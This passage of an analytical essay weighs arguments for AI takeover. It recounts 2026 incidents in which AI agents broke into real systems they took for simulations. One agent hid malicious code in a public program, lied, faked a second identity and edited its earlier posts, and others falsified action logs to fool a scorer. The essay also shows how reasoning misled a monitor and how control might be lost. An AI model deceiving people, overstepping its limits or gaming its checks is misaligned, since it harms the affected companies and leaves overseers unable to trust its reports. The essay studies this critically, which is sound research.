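Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July the company therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September it had changed its mind, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

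For the main evidence, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, but during the incident the model's output had clearly identified them as such in only about 1% of cases. For example, it treated the security scanners that installed its package as scripted characters in the exercise.

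The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with stronger clues that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but carried on about as often as before. Only telling the model outright that the system was real made it abandon that approach every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

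This behaviour was misaligned because nobody at Anthropic wanted the model to attack real companies, and the model had enough evidence to realise that it might be doing so. But it was not a plan to outmanoeuvre anyone. In all four cases, Anthropic found that a single copy of the model had kept to its assigned task and had not tried to hide what it did.

It is less clear how sincere Mythos 5's mistake was. When researchers paused the replay to ask whether its actions might do real harm, it answered yes 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described the answer as a private note. Tools for examining the model's internal activity also gave weak signs that it was less sure than it claimed.

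### An agent that lied to people

Anthropic's assessment doesn't cover AISI's case, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a change to myNetwork, a public program for scanning networks, and hid malicious code in the change. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the code and warned the project's maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

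The agent denied it. It then opened a second account in the name of a German engineer, and used that account to vouch for the change and press the maintainer to accept it. The agent also edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Carrier Management (2026), which carried the Reuters story, quotes Demir as saying that the counterarguments made him second-guess himself. The maintainer refused the change.

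In this case a model tried to outmanoeuvre people, and two people beat it. It came close, making one of them doubt a correct judgment, as the persuasion experiments would suggest. The maintainer had a second opinion, which participants in those experiments did not. AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that the people were real, but it saw one odd hint that the deception was deliberate. The Record reports that a smaller model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning refused at one point to continue, on the grounds that it would not help with such plans.

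The agents that attacked Hugging Face also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Greenblatt and the other investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This may not be very reassuring, since people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

### Would capable models act against people's wishes?

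Step 5 of the argument requires a disposition as well as an ability. The incidents provide some of the first evidence about disposition from outside the laboratory, though some commentators think they provide very little. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, says the OpenAI case is more about containment than about an attacker. The developer Simon Willison holds the testers responsible, and his post about the *Incident Report* (2026) describes AISI as having accidentally attacked others while running models with their safety filters off. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* notes that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without being prompted to.

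At the other extreme, the blog post *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* argues that AIs are "already out of control". OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

Poor containment explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why so many carried on when the signs were clear, or why one invented a German engineer. AISI had misconfigured some of its tests, which made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. However, all these models had instructions to attack something, which few ordinary users give. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during such a test can fall more than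 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

The disposition also doesn't simply grow with ability. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and measured how often each model did something severely harmful.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
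| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Training seems to matter more. Anthropic prepared exercises that rewarded a model for giving up when a task was impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found the model more pleasant to use without them. It now calls the omission a mistake. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, while a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

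These findings are encouraging if companies know which behaviours to train out of their models, but less so if commercial pressure favours a model that never gives up. The example of Mythos 5 suggests that commercial pressure can have this effect.

The newer models did serious harm in these simulations only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. In these incidents, the belief that nothing was real made models behave worse, so a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in real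 use.

The incidents show that some capable models, when blocked on an assigned task, will break limits they have reason to think people care about. They give much less support to the fear of a system with goals of its own. The closest case was at OpenAI, where some agents dropped their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group. Even there, copies of the same model disagreed. Some read the message board, described the attack as unethical and refused to join. Another hesitated but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

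### What case reports leave out

A case report describes what went wrong, but usually doesn't show how often the same conditions led to no incident. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found ten among 122, or about one in 12. The true rate for a model that is stuck on a task and has a way out could be higher than either, because nobody has counted how many of the uneventful runs put the model in that position.

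Companies also control most of the evidence. OpenAI set the dates that outside investigators could examine, agreed with them which questions to cover, and could remove non-public information from their findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that OpenAI was forthcoming and that they stand by their conclusions, but they admit that some of their drafting decisions were affected by worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Companies may also have reasons to exaggerate. An analyst at Constellation Research joked that Anthropic was boasting about having hacked three companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

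The most serious gap in the record is that successful deception goes unreported, which probably makes agents look clumsier than they are. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't detected the break-ins. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

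A model's written reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer as well. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

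## How far skill makes up for fewer resources

OpenAI ended the attack on Hugging Face by stopping the tests, without having to outwit the agents. Step 5 of the argument, that a system able to outwit people could escape their control, assumes that enough skill can overcome advantages like the ability to turn the system off. Companies and governments also have money, large staffs and legal backing, while an AI system starts with only what people let it use.

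How much skill can offset is a question of degree, and chess is one of the few contests in which anyone has measured it.

### Chess without a queen

The Elo formula converts the difference between two chess players' ratings into an expected result. If the stronger player is d points ahead, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of about 76%, 400 gives about 91% and 800 gives 99%. The formula can also estimate a rating from results, so someone who scores 76% against opponents rated 2700 has performed like a player rated 2900.

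In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Volunteers have adapted Leela, a free chess program far stronger than any person, to play this way. Some of the results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on computers at home, posted the others in two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

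| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponents | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | won 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
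| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | lost 14–20 |
| Queen | 1 min | players rated over 3000 on the site Lichess at this speed | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses |

In one-minute games, even the best players couldn't get a winning score with an extra queen. Kaufman reported in early 2025 that they needed two minutes, or one minute plus a second per move. In three-minute games, an extra rook is not enough for most of the world's top 50. With an hour or more, Kaufman estimates that a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600, would break even with an extra knight, and an international master, rated about 2400, with an extra rook. By the Elo formula, that 200-point difference means a player who breaks even with an extra knight would score about 76% with an extra rook.

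Thinking time makes a bigger difference. With a rook missing, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. It moved quickly in both, so most of this nearly 600-point gap probably comes from its opponents having longer to think. But the two groups of opponents were very different, and many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who may have been better than their ratings. Counting only the titled players there, the gap is about 500 points, still far more than the difference between a knight and a rook.

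Leela makes up for the missing piece by avoiding even exchanges. As Kaufman explains, having 8 units of material against 9 is better than having 4 against 5. Keeping more pieces on the board also gives the opponent more chances to make mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some people lost with 92%.

Experts underestimated how much skill could make up for missing pieces in chess. After Nakamura lost 14–2 to the engine Leela, which started each game without a knight, Kaufman suggested in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that a rook would be the right handicap at the same speed. Nakamura had also expected the extra material to help him more than it did.

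### What chess leaves out

The handicaps in odds chess are small. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), each side starts with 39 points of material. Without its queen, Leela has 30, or 77% of what its opponent has. An AI system trying to escape its developer would start with a far smaller share of the developer's resources. One version of Leela starts without its queen and both rooks, which leaves it about half its material. However, *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* includes a warning that the statistics probably overstate the program's strength.

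Chess may also overstate how much skill helps, because both players see the whole board and the rules never change. The human player can't call for reinforcements or cut the power. Leela could lose to Benjamin and play again the next day, while a system caught trying to escape may not get another attempt.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates three limits on what people can do. In chess the limit is computation, which a machine can increase, but Narayanan thinks most tasks aren't like chess. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge. A cleverer researcher still has to wait for the results of a drug trial.

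In other ways, chess understates what skill can do. In a war or a business dispute, the weaker side can sometimes invent new tools, hide its position and persuade people on the other side to defect, none of which Leela can do in a chess game.

### A few hundred Spaniards

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used three conquests of the early 16th century as precedents for an AI takeover: Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs, Francisco Pizarro's defeat of the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean. He was answering people who think an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined, or grew towards that much faster than everyone else.

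Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook, describes how Pizarro's small force ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had about 40,000 soldiers nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom in gold, then executed him anyway. Afonso, who came from a small country, usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo argues that Europe had no obvious technological lead over India, China or the Middle East at the time.

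One objection is that these victories owed much to disease. Smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits it as much as military resources and strategy for Cortés's victory. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, but that success is the least dramatic of the examples because Afonso mostly took trading ports and did not conquer empires.

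The Spaniards also had guns and horses, which their opponents lacked. If these decided the outcome, the Spaniards won at least partly through superior resources rather than by outmanoeuvring their opponents. The conquests would then be a precedent for AI only if it could invent or obtain weapons that people didn't have.

The conquistadors also had many local allies, who had their own quarrels with the Aztec and Inca rulers. This help makes the victories less astonishing, but it may be the most worrying part of the story for the argument about AI. Cortés made up for a lack of soldiers by finding people who already wanted to fight his enemy, and Spain later asserted its authority over those allies as well.

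Three successes are also weak evidence of how likely small expeditions were to succeed. A fair test would include the failures, most of which are much less famous. For example, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived.

### Humans and other apes

Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, but people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. A common explanation is that people are more intelligent, which seems to imply that a system more intelligent than people would decide what happens to us. Human brains aren't very different from those of other apes, so a small step beyond human intelligence might bring an enormous gain in power.

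In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that individual intelligence explains human success. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American benefits from knowledge passed down from earlier generations and from the cooperation of millions of strangers. A system only as clever as a person would have little power without access to that knowledge and cooperation. The small differences between human and ape brains may also have mattered because they helped people communicate, in which case a further increase in intelligence need not have a similar effect.

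Grace also points to the Manhattan Project, which needed about 100,000 people and several years to build the atomic bomb, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, worked on it. By this reasoning, a single system somewhat smarter than von Neumann should not be able to design and build better weapons than a whole society can.

Grace argues that even within one society, intelligence gives people only a modest advantage. An IQ of 130 goes with roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more income a year than an average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than their voters. Grace points out that people can differ greatly in skill, in reply to the objection that they may be too alike for such comparisons to show what a much greater intelligence could do. The best chess players are about 2,000 Elo points above the worst, so by the Elo formula the weaker player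 would score about one point in 100,000 games.

Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and coordinating with each other. This greatly weakens the reassurance, because the threat would come from many well-connected systems instead of one isolated genius. But people would still decide whether those systems could own property, hold office or keep their earnings. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

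Corporations also complicate the argument, because people mostly keep them under control even though they are more capable than any individual and their goals don't match everyone else's. One explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing. AI agents sometimes refuse too, as some did at OpenAI, but a company can't count on that when hundreds of other agents join in the wrongdoing.

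### Capability and power

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against equating intelligence with power in their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to split the "slippery" idea of intelligence into capability and power. People and organisations can still decide what an extremely capable system is allowed to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

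In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them however quickly it improves its own design. For instance, a better model would not automatically gain a bank licence. This is a direct objection to Bostrom's idea that a system could use one skill to acquire the others.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that games like Diplomacy mislead people about where power comes from. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the government he leads, not because he could out-plan everyone else. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, even though Britain became a world power partly because it had many people like him.

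Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions that recent results can test. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, objects that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good as possible at forecasting. They reply that human ability includes tools and training, and that good teams may already be close to the limit of what is predictable.

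Professional forecasters and the best bots tied, which fits the first prediction so far. The second looks less secure, because Claude was better than human persuaders at talking quiz takers into wrong answers that cost them money. But those quiz takers had little to lose, and the human persuaders were not professionals.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most doubtful claim is that it is not "particularly hard" to control AI without first giving it the right goals. In 2026 several leading developers failed to contain models during their own tests. In AISI's case, though, human code reviewers stopped the agent. Institutions can limit a capable system, but only if people set up the limits correctly and keep enforcing them.

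### Copies, speed and human help

A reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people. The same reply applies to Grace's point about the Manhattan Project, because a developer with enough computers could run 100,000 copies. The copies would still need uranium and factories to build a bomb, and someone else would own the computers they ran on. Copies also tend to share blind spots, as the two agents running Anthropic's shop did.

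Speed could help an AI system as it helps Leela. If longer thinking time improves people's play by 500 or 600 points, the side with more resources has reason to slow the contest down. Banks can hold a large transfer overnight, and courts can take months over a decision. But delay works only when people know they are in a contest, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins.

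An AI system could also get human help, as Cortés did. It might pay people, persuade them or work for someone who already has authority. Working for someone in authority avoids much of Patel's objection, since the system would not need hundreds of millions of people to trust it if they already obeyed its ally. Grace imagines AI systems that can't vote or own anything but speak so movingly that some people willingly hand them power. So far, the persuasion experiments have obtained signatures and small donations, which require much less commitment than joining a dangerous conspiracy.

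People might also give up control without being outwitted. OpenAI could stop its tests more easily than a hospital could switch off an AI it relied on for every shift and prescription. Patel expects automated firms to beat their rivals through normal competition, which would push other firms to automate. Each decision to automate might make sense by itself but still leave people less able to stop the systems later.

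Slow institutions limit how fast AI systems can gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor stresses that even capable systems gain power in the world only through the choices of people and institutions. Dependence on AI also grows through such choices, but people can make them without intending that result.

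### When defenders have AI too

The organisers of the Lichess challenge would not pay the prize to anyone they suspected of using a chess program. The rule was essential because a person with an extra rook and a strong program would almost certainly beat Leela. Outside chess, people defending a bank or a power grid can use any program they like.

Grace therefore compares AI systems with people who have the best available tools. An AI system making pictures in 2022 was much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using 2022 tools. If both sides of a lawsuit have brilliant AI lawyers, the balance between them may barely change. The side with more money can also run more copies of its AI, which could strengthen the defenders' existing advantage.

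A person using an AI tool is slower than an AI system that acts by itself. Grace expects this to matter most in brief, fast tasks, and much less in large decisions where there is time to consult the tool. One reader objects that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems working together will beat a person working with one. In a cyber attack that takes seconds, defenders may have to let their own AI act without asking, trusting it with the powers they are trying to protect.

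The defenders' model also has to be good enough. In Anthropic's market, people with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't seem to notice. Defenders can sometimes do better without a stronger model, though. Anthropic greatly improved its monitor just by hiding Mythos 5's reasoning from it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for strengthening society's defences through ordinary policymaking instead of restricting which models companies can release. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for this. The slow adoption they describe makes the problem harder, because a hospital may need years to approve and install an AI defence, while an attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out.

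## How fast the remaining gaps could close

Step 4 of the argument is that the remaining capability gaps could close soon. The simplest way to judge it is to extend the trend in METR's time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach a month.

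That takes about a year if the horizon doubles every 105 days, and two years if it doubles every seven months. METR (2026) gives seven months for its original data, and 105 days is near the middle of its newer estimates. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months and reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

A model that could do tasks lasting a working month half the time would still be unreliable at much shorter ones. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on 14-hour tasks but 80% of the time only on one-hour tasks. If that ratio holds, the one-month model would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 hours. Reaching 80% on month-long tasks would take another 3.8 doublings in task length, or 13 months at the faster rate.

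According to Todd, many people expect the trend to steepen, because a model that has learned to plan and correct itself over several weeks may need to learn little more to do the same over several months. One of Todd's readers objected that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can build a large feature alone isn't yet ready to run a project with a million lines of code.

Extending a trend also assumes that research continues at its recent pace, but AI now does some of that research, which could change the pace. METR's published time horizons are a poor guide to the size of this effect, because they cover only public models, and AI companies do their research with newer ones.

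### Inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For the assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR called the access to internal data "unprecedented", but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

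METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on them matches ability in the wider world.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

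When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its later growth, or perhaps its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding recent ones raises it from about 1.7 to 1.9. This makes it hard to read the data as a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos, as the public models alone would allow.

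METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 100% faster than before, AI would account for about 80 percentage points of that increase. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause. Other factors probably helped in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

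Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. The company had the right to cut any non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Midway through the work, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access for criticising the cuts.

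Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones, even though a company that has recently sold shares to the public has an interest in looking as if it is pulling ahead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the speedup had passed two.

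METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The feedback loop

If AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, which could speed it up again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages:

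1. Better models supply more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on having computers for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better models.

A loop like this can speed up or slow down, because improvements also get harder to find. Suppose each new model increases research effort by 50%, and each improvement takes 30% more effort than the last. Each improvement then takes 87% as long as the previous one (1.3/1.5). If each improvement takes 70% more effort, it takes 13% longer than the last, and progress slows even as AI does more of the work. Forecasters call the first case an intelligence explosion if it continues until AI is far better than people.

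METR's findings changed Davidson's view of the first stage most. Two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have added more labour than Davidson expected. The third stage also looks somewhat stronger, since some of the faster progress may have come from improvements becoming easier to find.

The second stage is the most uncertain. Progress at Anthropic sped up although training compute grew no faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps without extra computers, but not against the more moderate view that a shortage of computers will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers can't discover them until the computers to train such models exist. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the coming year, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic removed its analysis of several potential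 bottlenecks.

The choice of formula can settle this question almost by itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is research labour and C is the computing power for experiments:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

In one version of the model, with compute (C) held fixed, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast and a thousand times the labour makes it 45 times as fast, with no upper limit. In the other, every new idea needs a minimum number of experiments, which caps the speed of progress however much labour is added. Both versions could fit the results so far, because nobody has yet had a thousand times the labour.

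Davidson thinks the evidence for an intelligence explosion is real but not overwhelming, and that it "could still go either way". Automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the feedback loop of AI improving AI never accelerated.

### The case for 2027

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see what Anthropic removed.

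A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how well its developers' methods use that compute. If the two have contributed equally to progress in the past and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Better methods in turn come from labour and experiments. If those matter equally, and the company runs no more experiments than before, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that labour has to increase roughly tenfold, and stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

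A tenfold speed-up increases a researcher's output more than nine assistants would, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's tenfold figure. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

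Lifland and colleagues also moved their forecasts earlier. They estimate from METR's figures that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 below 4%. METR's report is the biggest reason they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. The table shows the dates each of their methods produces.

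| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste (judging which experiments are worth running) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can drive the loop | some time in 2027 |
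| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

Six methods mostly agree on one year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own figures. The February date is especially fragile. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the runs of their model in which AI speeds up progress about as much as METR estimates. These runs were a small minority before the update, and they are the ones in which everything happens quickly. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.3, the method has kept the wrong runs. Also requiring a slower pace in May 2026, which seems reasonable, makes the dates later.

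Lifland and colleagues say they do not know why their model missed the acceleration, which it had given a 4% chance. The model may be badly wrong about how AI research works, or the measurement of the acceleration may be too high. Filtering the model's runs does not correct for either problem.

### Are researchers really seven times faster?

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later had doubts. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments probably explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. On Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

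Anthropic would have had good reason to add computers, since researchers who produce more code and ideas need more computers for testing. When Tadepalli allows for this growth in computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

AI might still be the reason Anthropic bought the extra computers. But a loop that needs more computers at each step, unlike one that runs on better software alone, can't go faster than companies can obtain chips, electricity and money.

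Tadepalli also finds the reported speed-ups implausible. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, in which Anthropic's staff answered with emoji. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) also criticised the small sample and framing of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Asking for a multiple may also inflate the answers. Tadepalli suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to call themselves 1,100% more productive.

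Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious figure, a sevenfold speed-up, to show how AI could explain METR's result. It means that AI helps as much as having every researcher do everything seven times as fast, including meetings and thinking, a measure that Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls "serial labor acceleration". Greenblatt's formula shows what Anthropic should be willing to give up for this:

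- **Computing power.** Labour that is seven times as fast makes software progress 7^0.55, or about 2.9, times as fast. A company that cut its experiments to 9% of their former level would lose the same amount, because 0.09^0.45 is about 1/2.9. It should therefore rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than its models.
- **Researchers.** Extra people help less than extra speed, because they have to coordinate. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of people, a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times as many. The company should rather fire 48 of every 49 researchers, or 98%, than lose its models.

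Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The same arithmetic gives a speed-up of 1.34 for the first answer and 1.29 for the second. These results are close, which suggests that people had thought about the trade-off. The answers imply that AI makes overall progress only 10–12% faster.

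However, the survey compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, when GPT-5.2 was new. Multiplying this by the survey's figure gives about 1.8, still far below seven. The answers also come from a different company, and some researchers may have been reluctant to trade colleagues for software, even in a hypothetical question.

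Anthropic's code output suggests a higher figure than the survey does. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as fast. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is generous to AI, which can write more code than a program needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

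Scepticism about self-reports has a mixed record. In the spring, staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Todd thought this was too high, and mentions an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated their gains from AI. Greenblatt's estimate was 1.6 times, which Todd calculated would speed up overall progress about 1.2 times. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which was much too low if METR is right.

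Davidson also argues that if extra labour from AI doesn't explain the faster progress, then either research effort produces more improvement than people thought, which also makes the loop stronger, or other inputs grew faster. Tadepalli thinks other inputs grew faster. Data on Anthropic's spending on computers for experiments would do much to settle the question, but outsiders can't see that spending in enough detail.

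Google DeepMind's recent progress also counts against the view that the gaps will close fast. Tadepalli had expected the company to fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with their research. Instead, its latest Gemini models have nearly caught up on benchmarks. If help from AI already determined who was ahead, catching up should have become harder. Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still be behind in unreleased models.

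### Beyond AI research

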